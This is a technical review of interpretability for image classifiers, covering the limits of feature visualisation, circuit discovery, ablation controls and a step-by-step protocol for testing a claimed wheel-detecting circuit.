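Proposition 1 states that someone who guesses the midpoint between f_min and f_max for every image, with no understanding of the network, will never be wrong by more than half the range. Theorem 1 states that no decoder can guarantee a smaller error if all one knows is that f is a neural network. For any decoder and any visualisation, there is a network with exactly that visualisation for which the decoder is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

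Two simple functions of one pixel show why. Let x be the pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1:

| x | x⁴ | 1 − (1 − x)⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.0039 | 0.6836 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.9375 |
| 0.75 | 0.3164 | 0.9961 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both functions have their minimum, 0, at x = 0 and their maximum, 1, at x = 1, so their visualisations are identical. But at x = 0.5, one is close to 0 and the other is close to 1. Any single guess for the value at that point is off by at least 0.4375, half the gap between the two values, for at least one of the functions. This minimum error approaches 0.5 as the powers increase.

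The proof uses two functions made of straight segments. One stays at its minimum until halfway and then rises, while the other reaches its maximum by halfway. A large enough ReLU network can reproduce both exactly, so the theorem applies to neural networks.

Theorem 2 concerns an easier question, whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. For the two functions in the table, the correct answer at x = 0.5 is "minimum" for the first and "maximum" for the second. Someone who has only the visualisation must give the same answer for both, and so will be wrong about one of them.

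### Knowing more about the unit

Additional assumptions give only limited help. Both functions in the table rise steadily, so knowing that a unit never decreases as x grows doesn't separate them. Convexity is a stronger assumption, because the graph of a convex function never goes above the straight line between two of its points. With these extremes, a convex function can't exceed 0.5 at x = 0.5, which rules out the second function. But x and x⁴ are both convex, and at x = 0.75 they equal 0.75 and 0.32, on opposite sides of the midpoint. By Theorem 3, the guaranteed error for convex functions can't fall below a quarter of the range.

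| What one knows about f | Do the extremes predict f(x)? | Do they show which extreme f(x) is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It is monotonic, convex, or made of straight pieces | No | No |
| It can't be steeper than a certain limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
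| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The limit on steepness has to be very tight. A function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and is never steeper than 1, must be the straight line. A limit of 2 already permits both functions from the proof.

Weighted sums matter most for circuits, because every pre-activation is one. A two-pixel unit that computes 3a − b has the maximal image (1, 0), with a value of 3, and the minimal image (0, 1), with a value of −1. A unit that computes a − 3b + 2 has the same extreme images and values. But two white pixels give 2 in the first unit and 0 in the second, and two black pixels give 0 and 2. The first unit depends mainly on pixel a and the second mainly on pixel b, and comparing their extreme images would not show this difference.

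One more fact is enough to tell the two units apart. If the bias is 0, or if the unit gives 0 on two black pixels, only 3a − b fits. Geirhos and colleagues also note that adding a penalty to the search can help with simple units like these. If pixel values had no limits and the search subtracted (a² + b²)/2, the best images would be (3, −1) for the first unit and (1, −3) for the second, so each image's pixel values would equal its unit's weights.

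The theorems assume someone who has only the extremes of a black box, whereas a researcher who studies a circuit normally has its weights and can run it on any image. They are a serious objection to labelling the wheel unit from its pictures alone, but they apply much less to someone who has also read the 13 kernels of a pruned circuit and measured its activations on 2,000 photographs.

### From the worst case to trained networks

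The theorems are also worst-case results. They measure a decoder by its largest error on any possible image, including random noise that no camera would produce. A person could predict a unit's response to every photograph in ImageNet and still fail by this standard. The two-function example doesn't depend on the worst case, since the functions differ by 0.6 on average over the whole range, but it doesn't show that training produces such pairs of functions.

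Geirhos and colleagues think their counterexamples are simple enough for training to produce, but they leave open how often it does so. They also address the apparent conflict with the Tübingen experiments, in which people predicted activations better than chance. They suggest that a person's assumptions may happen to fit a particular unit, but nobody can reliably tell in advance which units they fit.

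Other work suggests that the middle of the activation range, where the theorems leave most room for error, matters in practice. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that masking lower ranges of activation in the last layer before the classifier changed the network's predictions about as much as masking the highest range. If the network used only its strongest activations, masking those should have changed its predictions far more.

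Strongly activating examples can also miss something important. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) presents a case in which the examples that activated an output most showed no sign of a bias the model was known to have learned, but examples from the middle of the activation range did. This case is much closer to a researcher's situation than x⁴ is, although one case doesn't show how common the problem is.

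Geirhos and colleagues also tested their theory's prediction that simpler units should be easier to understand from optimised images. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started the search from photographs that activated the unit strongly and measured how sharply the search changed direction from one step to the next. People had tended to predict units better when the search turned less at the start, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and score. The correlation was weaker over all 512 steps. A second measure, the distance of the search's route from a straight line, had almost no correlation with people's scores (0.02). The team calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right because only one of the two measures was related to people's scores.

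### Images that stay closer to photographs

The most direct reply to the path-similarity test came from *Feature Accentuation*, which starts the search from a photograph x₀ instead of noise. The method maximises the target feature and subtracts a penalty for moving the activations in an early layer away from the photograph's:

f(x) − λ · ‖ A(x) − A(x₀) ‖

Here A is the list of activations in the chosen layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method also applies the same random crops and noise to both images at each step.

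When the test used Pearson correlation averaged over all layers, ordinary optimised images again did poorly. The accentuated images correlated more with photographs of the class than those photographs did with one another. The images became less like photographs when there was no penalty, and a very strong penalty made them match well in early layers but less well in later ones.

The paper takes this as evidence that the network processes accentuated images along a natural route. That is partly true, but the penalty favours part of what the test measures. An image that starts as a photograph and is penalised for changing its early activations will score well in early layers. The later layers are better evidence because the penalty doesn't act on them directly.

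An optimised image's activations could correlate more strongly with those of real photographs than the photographs' activations do with each other, merely by exaggerating what is typical of the class. Suppose each photograph's activations are a common pattern plus an equal amount of variation unique to that photograph. Two photographs' activations would then have a correlation of 0.5, but the common pattern alone would have a correlation of 0.71 with each of them.

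Accentuation also shows how a photograph could excite the feature more, rather than what in the photograph already excites it. When the researchers accentuated the classes that a photograph of an iguana inhibited most, one result had features of a school bus, although the network had detected nothing bus-like in the original. They recommend showing changes only where a heatmap indicates that the original photograph already contributed to the feature. In a small prediction test on atypical photographs, people scored 58.4% with accentuated images and 55.9% with the best dataset photographs. The paper reports a significant advantage, but the standard errors were about five percentage points.

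Görgün and colleagues' VITAL method generates images that imitate the activations photographs produce inside a network. They plotted images of five dog breeds by their activations in the layer before the classifier. Images from the older Fourier method all fell at one point, away from all the photographs, while VITAL's fell in the middle of the photographs of the right breeds. As with accentuation, VITAL had optimised its images for much the same property that the plot displayed.

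Zhou and colleagues attribute the problem to searching for a single best image. A process's most probable outcome can be very unlike its usual ones. If a coin lands on heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but almost every actual sequence has around 600. An optimised image can be atypical in the same way. Drawing many images from their diffusion model should better show the variety of things that activate a feature, but they didn't compare paths through the network.

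Realistic images can activate a network differently from photographs with matching objects, so a natural appearance wouldn't establish that an optimised image reveals how photographs are processed. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) paired photographs of scenes with diffusion images of similar content and compared activations in the last dense layer of an InceptionV3 classifier. For neurons whose label matched an object in the photograph, the photograph produced the higher activation in 66% of comparisons with images generated from a list of objects, and in 74% of comparisons with images generated from both the photograph and the list. The second figure is surprising because those images kept the photograph's layout, although they were made with an older version of the generator. None of the images came from a search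 for maximal activation, so the study doesn't test the method of Zhou and colleagues.

An optimised image can pass the path test and still lead a reader to mislabel a unit. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which cows always stand on grass. A unit might respond only to the grass, while its optimised image shows a realistic cow in a meadow. The image would activate the same units as the photographs, and a reader would call this unit a cow detector.

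### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it, and always combining them with other evidence, including dataset photographs. They advise anyone who proposes a new way of making such images to run the path-similarity test. Strongly activating photographs pass this test by definition, but the argument from extremes also applies to them, because two functions can share their top five or ten images and differ elsewhere. Someone can also alter a network so that its optimised images mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

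*Probing the Probes* contains a good example of exploratory use. It compares two ways of finding a direction in a network's activations for a concept such as "boat". One of them uses outlines of the objects, and images optimised for the directions it found showed boats with less water, cars with less road and horses with less grass. This suggests measuring how strongly each boat direction responds to a boat on a trailer and to an empty lake, since the images alone can't establish how much either direction depends on water.

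## Controls and interventions that test a visual interpretation

Anyone who searches enough channels for a wheel detector will find something that looks like one. Suppose that wheels appear in 10% of a dataset's photographs, and that a channel has nothing to do with wheels, so its nine strongest photographs are in effect a random draw. The chance that at least five of the nine contain a wheel is about 0.0009. In a network with 1,000 such channels, a researcher should expect to find about one with five or more wheel photographs among its top nine, and those nine would look like the top photographs of a real wheel detector.

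The remedy is to form a guess from those photographs and test it on others. If the researcher predicts that at least five of the nine strongest photographs in a second dataset will also contain wheels, the unrelated channel has only a 0.0009 chance of passing. The researcher has to make the prediction before seeing the new photographs, because afterward they can easily broaden "wheels" to "round things" or "vehicles".

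### Curves, angles and hand-written weights

The study of InceptionV1's curve detectors is still the fullest example of this kind of testing. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues separate four claims that someone might make by calling a unit a curve detector:

- Causality: the unit responds to curves, and not to something that tends to accompany them.
- Generality: it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
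- Purity: it has no second function.
- Family: the ten curve units in the layer cover all orientations between them.

The team relies on optimised images and attribution to show causality, because a search that starts from noise ends in a curve. This is the weakest part of the case, since Geirhos and colleagues later proved how little can be learned about a function from its extremes.

Drawings provide better evidence than photographs because the researcher controls everything in them. A drawing of a single arc, for example, contains none of the clocks that appear in unit 3b:379's top photographs. The team drew arcs at many orientations and curvatures and recorded the unit's activation for each. The best drawings resembled the curve in the unit's optimised image and activated it up to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average. Colour made little difference, but some barely visible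 changes in orientation or curvature moved the activation by several standard deviations. The unit is therefore a fragile curve detector, and well-chosen photographs would not have revealed that fragility.

The unit also responded somewhat to straight edges at the right orientation, so it might have been detecting any shape with roughly the right slant. The team tested this by drawing angles. The unit responded weakly when either side of an angle lined up with the preferred curve, and most strongly when the angle as a whole came closest to the curve's shape. When the team rounded off the corner in stages, the peak activation rose at every stage, which slant alone can't explain.

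Sometimes the rival label is the correct one. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, an article from the same project, describes units that respond where fine detail meets a smooth area. These units often fire at the edges of objects, so "boundary detector" would fit many of the photographs, but that label would be wrong because the units also fire at such changes where no object ends.

The rotated photographs support the claim that the units form a family, since another unit took over as each one's response faded. The ten units' coverage of orientations has some gaps, two of them large. According to the team, other units that respond to curves in two orientations help to fill these gaps.

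Purity is the hardest claim to establish, because a second function might appear only in weak responses, which are far more common than strong ones. The team therefore weighted each activation level by how often it occurs. A response of 1,000 in one image out of 1,000 adds 1 to the average, while a response of 50 in one image out of ten adds 5. By this measure, images that Cammarata had labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output. The team attributes the rest to labelling errors and misfires on noisy images. That may be right, since his labelling missed some faint curves, but part of the remaining 45% could still come from a second function.

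Photographs can also correct an interpretation based on drawings. In tests with drawn curves, unit 4a:406 looks like a detector of upward-facing curves with confusing extra responses at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how the network builds curves from lines and edges. They then tested this account by writing a neural network by hand that uses the same core ideas. On drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, its units give approximately the same responses as the originals. If the account had left out an essential step, the hand-written units would probably have failed. The match shows that the algorithm is sufficient to produce these responses, although a different algorithm might produce them too. A stricter test would be to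 replace the original units with the hand-written ones and measure how well the network still classifies photographs.

### Removing a circuit from the network

A unit can respond to curves or wheels without having any effect on the network's answer. Ablation can show whether it has one.

Kwon and colleagues did this for the circuits they traced in three vision transformers. They set the circuits' neurons to zero and, for comparison, did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. These are the networks' accuracies in per cent:

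| Network | Intact | Random neurons removed | Circuit neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 76.61 | 77.19 | 58.47 |
| Swin-T | 81.92 | 81.34 | 36.92 |
| CLIP-ViT | 62.19 | 59.75 | 23.78 |
| Average | 73.57 | 72.76 | 39.72 |

Removing the circuits caused an average drop of 33.85 percentage points, compared with 0.81 for removing random neurons. Without the random control, a reader couldn't tell whether removing any group of neurons that size would have had the same effect.

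For four convolutional networks, the team measured the output score before softmax and added a control that removed only neurons from outside the circuits. In ResNet50, removing the circuits lowered the average score from 17.17 to 6.41, while removing random neurons lowered it only to 15.66 and removing neurons from outside the circuits only to 16.12. The contrast was much smaller in MobileNetV3, where removing the circuits lowered the score from 17.34 to 12.95 and removing random neurons lowered it to 15.01. The drop from removing the circuits was therefore less than twice the drop from removing random neurons.

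The random control may also be too easy to beat. Each circuit starts from a neuron whose activation for the image is among the top 1% across the dataset, whereas many randomly chosen neurons will be barely active, and setting a neuron to zero has no effect if it is already at zero. A stricter control would remove neurons that are as active as the circuit's but don't belong to it.

A drop in accuracy doesn't test whether a circuit's label is correct. If removing a supposed wheel circuit makes the network worse at everything, the circuit matters, but perhaps not for wheels specifically. Kwon and colleagues came closer to testing labels when they examined a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, that ResNet50 had classified as a soccer ball. Zeroing a circuit whose pictures resembled soccer balls raised the score for "schipperke", and so did doubling the activations of a circuit whose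 pictures resembled the dog. Both effects fit the labels. The example suggests a good test but doesn't fully carry it out, because it covers one photograph and the team displayed the circuits with the most influence.

### A network trained on known combinations

Testing a label by ablation is easier if the researcher knows which concepts the network needs. In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) set up such a case by fine-tuning InceptionV1 on 60,000 images from a dataset they created, called CatFish. Each image contains two small ImageNet photographs on a plain background, such as a tabby cat and a pair of pyjamas, and the correct answer is the combination "tabby-pajama". The 20 combinations are made from ten ordinary classes.

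To find the circuit for a concept such as "tabby", they used 25 images that each contained two tabbies. They scored the link from an earlier unit m to a later unit n by multiplying the size of m's activation by the rate at which n's response changes with it:

score(m, n) = |a_m| · ∂‖a_n‖ / ∂a_m

Here a_m and a_n are the activations of the two units, and ‖a_n‖ is the overall size of n's response. The method averages the scores over the images and picks a fixed number of units in each layer. It then goes back and forth through the layers, reselecting the units most strongly linked to those selected in neighbouring layers, until the selection stops changing.

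The intervention blocks the circuit near its start and leaves the other units in the next layer as they were:

1. Run the image through the network and save the activations in the first two layers of the circuit.
2. Set the circuit's units in the earlier layer to zero and recompute the later layer.
3. In the later layer, restore the saved values of all units outside the circuit.
4. Continue to the output.

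If the circuit represents tabbies, blocking it should lower accuracy on the combinations that include a tabby and not change accuracy on the others. Blocking it did lower accuracy on the tabby combinations, but accuracy on the others rose slightly, which the team attributes to the network no longer giving tabby answers by mistake.

Rajaram and colleagues ran a harder control that Kwon and colleagues lacked, blocking the most active units. This had a significant effect, but a much smaller one than blocking the discovered circuit. Blocking random units had a negligible effect, and so did blocking the units with the largest weights. That last result could cast doubt on circuit diagrams such as the car circuit, which Olah and colleagues drew by following large weights. But their choice of units has some support, because Rajaram and colleagues' method recovered all four from 100 photographs of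 cars, along with other units that also responded to cars.

The best evidence comes from the network's mistakes. When the sports-car circuit was blocked and the network was shown a sports car with a loafer, it was about equally likely to choose any of the combinations that contain a loafer. It still recognized the loafer but no longer recognized the sports car. General damage to the network would be unlikely to cause such a specific error.

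The dataset's structure is known, but the label "tabby" for a circuit is less certain than it looks. Each part of a CatFish image is a whole photograph, so a circuit that responds to the furniture around tabbies could also pass all these tests.

### Photographs with the object painted out

To keep furniture and other background out of the circuit, Żukowska and colleagues use copies of the photographs with the object painted out. Their method, Vi-CD, tests the transformer's connections one by one, replacing each connection's values for the original photograph with its values for the copy. If the class score hardly changes, Vi-CD drops the connection from the circuit. For a zebra on grass, a connection that carries only information about the grass has nearly the same values for both images, so replacing them hardly changes the score and the connection is dropped.

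Removing an object from an image separates its effect from the background's, but doesn't separate the effects of its parts. If a whole car is removed, its wheels, windows and paint all disappear together. Testing a wheel circuit would require copies of the image in which only the wheels are missing.

On two transformers, the circuits needed about a tenth as many connections as those from the best competing method to reach similar accuracy. The team then used the same approach to find circuits for the response to typographic attacks, in which a word written on a photograph changes the classification. For example, CLIP may classify a picture of another object as an orange if the word "orange" appears on it.

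They found the circuits by comparing photographs with and without the written words. For each component, they averaged the difference between its normalised activations in the two cases, which gives a direction v. While the network runs, they remove the part of the component's activation h that points in this direction:

h′ = h − α · ReLU(c) · v, where c = (h · v) / ‖v‖²

The number α sets the strength of this steering. If h is (3, 1), v is (1, 0) and α is 1, the result is (0, 1). If h is (−3, 1), h does not change, because c is negative.

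With large lettering, steering reduced the success rate of the attacks from 39.1% to 2.8%. The effect on accuracy is more informative than the size of that drop, because the team reports results at the steering strength that cuts the success rate by 90%. Accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%, and accuracy on photographs with the misleading words rose from 34.7% to 50.0%. Words around the edge of the picture were harder to counter, and clean accuracy fell from 57.1% to 49.9%. Steering an equal number of connections outside the circuit did not have the same effect. This is good evidence that the circuits carry the influence of the written words, at least for the 13 words tested, which the team chose because they worked well as attacks.

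Żukowska and colleagues found that circuits for the same class overlapped only partly when they came from different photographs. The circuits had a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For example, two circuits of 100 connections that share 80 have a similarity of 80/120, or 0.67. The researchers suggest that several overlapping sets of connections can do the same job, but some of the differences could also come from incidental details of the particular photographs.

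### Repeating the search on random subsets

Anani and colleagues try to exclude channels that enter a circuit by accident by repeating the search 1,000 times. For each class they start with 50 photographs, and in each run they delete each photograph with a fixed probability and search for the circuit using the rest. A channel enters the final circuit only if the share of runs that select it is reliably above a threshold τ. For "African crocodile", this method kept a channel whose pictures show teeth and removed one whose pictures show a bird.

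This voting lets the team certify a circuit against up to r changes to the original set of photographs. If p is the probability of deleting a photograph, then

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With a threshold of 0.9 and a deletion rate of 0.9, log 0.6 / log 0.9 is 4.85, so r is 4.

If random deletion removes each photograph with probability p, it removes all r changed photographs with probability p^r, and the search then uses the same photographs as it would have without the changes. The share of votes for a channel can therefore change by at most 1 − p^r. With p = 0.9, four changes can move the share by at most 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34, so a share of 0.90 stays above 0.55. Five changes could lower it to 0.49 and reverse the majority.

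The proof therefore guarantees only that the majority vote won't change, which is slightly less than the paper claims. A channel with 91% of the votes could fall to 57% after four changes. Most runs would still select it, but a new search with a threshold of 0.9 would leave it out.

High deletion rates also require many photographs, since a rate of 0.9 leaves only about five out of 50. For most of the vision experiments, the team used a deletion rate of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.95, settings that cover only one change. With 1,000 photographs per class, they could cover 59 changes and still do better than ordinary circuits.

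To measure accuracy, the team set every channel outside a class's circuit to zero and counted how many of that class's photographs the network still classified correctly. These are the percentages for ResNet-101, at the best circuit size for each collection:

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78 | 83 | 95 |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings and poses) | 20 | 73 | 93 |
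| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 7 | 60 | 94 |
| ImageNet-C (blurred photographs) | 57 | 72 | 92 |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside ImageNet's classes) | 81 | 93 | 98 |

On ImageNet, the certified circuits kept 34% of the channels, while ordinary circuits kept 70%. On a vision transformer, certification raised the best accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

The high ResNet-101 scores don't show that the circuits can recognise anything. The test gives each circuit only images from its own class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. This may explain how a circuit scores 94% on photographs where the full network scores 7%. The circuits also assign 98% of ImageNet-O images to the expected class, presumably wrongly, since the paper describes ImageNet-O as a collection of objects that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. Testing the crocodile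 circuit on images of lizards and floating logs would show how often it mislabels other things as crocodiles.

A channel that passes the vote isn't necessarily meaningful either. Few photographs of crocodiles include a bird, so a bird channel loses votes when those photographs drop out. If nearly all crocodile photographs included muddy water, a channel for muddy water would pass easily. The method can apparently filter out some things that fairly often appear with the object, since channels for hands and wrists dropped out of the digital-watch circuit. But resampling can't separate two things that always appear together, which requires other photographs or edited ones.

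### Measuring heatmaps and counting optimised images

Pictures can contribute to these tests if researchers measure them instead of picking out good examples. Pegler, Steyrl and colleagues (2025), in *SpiderNets*, trained networks to predict how much fear a picture of a spider causes, on a scale from 0 to 100. They wanted to know whether the predictions depended on the spider. A researcher outlined the spiders in 281 pictures by hand, and the team compared the average Grad-CAM value inside each outline with the average outside it:

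Δμ = μ_in − μ_out

The average difference was positive for all four networks, and the effects were large to very large. The team used only pictures that were not in the network's training data, and did not rescale each heatmap separately, which would have hidden differences in strength.

Most of the heat can lie outside the outline even when the average is higher inside it. Suppose a spider covers 10% of a picture, and the average heat is 0.6 inside its outline and 0.2 outside. The difference of 0.4 is large, but three quarters of the total heat lies outside the spider. It would help to report both the difference in averages and the share of the total heat inside the outline.

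The spider's position could also inflate the result. If most spiders are near the middle of the picture and the heatmaps are usually brightest there, the difference will be positive even if the network ignores spiders. Measuring each heatmap with an outline from a different picture would show how much of the effect comes from position. For example, if the average difference is 0.4 with the correct outlines and 0.3 with outlines from other pictures, only 0.1 is specific to the spider in the picture.

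Pegler and colleagues ran a similar test on optimised images. They generated 500 images to maximise the fear predicted by their fine-tuned ResNet, then classified them using a ResNet without the fine-tuning. It labelled 83.8% of them as spiders, all as tarantulas. For another network, ConvNeXtV2, the figure was 13.0%, and the images showed no recognisable objects. The count covers all 500 images, so it is much better evidence than the nine the team chose to display.

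However, the classifier was not independent, because the fine-tuned ResNet began as the same network that classified its images. The two may well respond to images in ways that other networks don't, so a classifier with a different design and different training data would be a better test. The ResNet's average fear prediction for the images was also 157, far beyond the end of the scale, so they may reveal little about what separates a rating of 40 from one of 60. The 13.0% for ConvNeXtV2 doesn't show that its predictions are unrelated to spiders, because its heatmaps were also stronger inside the outlines. The optimisation may have failed to produce a readable picture.

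### Testing the claim "this circuit detects wheels"

A researcher could combine these methods to test a single claim, although none of the studies above carried out the whole sequence. Suppose a researcher has pruned a network to a few dozen kernels that feed one channel, and the maximally activating images suggest that the channel detects wheels. The researcher first writes down what counts as a wheel, for example the wheels of cars, bicycles and carts, but not clock faces or plates. The researcher also sets a pass mark for each step and sets aside several hundred photographs that were not used to find or name the circuit.

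1. Run the circuit by itself on the new photographs and compare its activations with the intact channel's, including those in the middle of the range. Do the same with 99 random circuits that have as many kernels in each layer and an unbroken path to the channel. If several of them match the channel just as well, nothing singles out this circuit.

2. Repeat the search on random subsets of the original photographs. If most of the kernels change from one run to the next, the words "this circuit" are unjustified, even if the channel does detect wheels.

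3. Draw new photographs at random from every part of the circuit's activation range, and ask people who can't see the activations which ones contain wheels. Many strong responses without a wheel would refute the label, and so would many clearly visible wheels with no response.

4. Try the rival labels, using clock faces, plates, drawn rings, and vehicles with their wheels hidden. If clocks and plates excite the circuit as much as wheels do, it detects round things. If the vehicles do, it probably detects vehicles.

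5. Paint out the wheels in some photographs, and in separate copies paint out equally large pieces of bodywork. The label fails if losing the wheels lowers the activation no more than losing the bodywork.

6. Choose a heatmap method whose maps change when the circuit's weights are randomised. Compare the heat inside outlines of the wheels with the heat inside outlines borrowed from other photographs. If there is no difference, the circuit's response does not appear to come from the wheels.

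7. Optimise several hundred images through the circuit and mix them with images optimised for other channels. Ask an unrelated classifier, and people who don't know the label, to name what they show. If the answer is usually "clock", the label is in trouble. Images that nobody can name settle nothing.

8. Remove the circuit from the intact network, and in a separate run remove equally active units from outside it. The scores for bicycles and carts should fall, and those for dogs and teapots should barely change. Equal damage to both groups would refute the claim that the network uses this circuit specifically for wheels. If nothing changes, other units may be doing the same work, so the circuit could still detect wheels without the network depending on it.

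A failure at the fourth step may suggest a better label, such as "dark rings". The researcher then needs new photographs to test that label, because they used the old ones to choose it.
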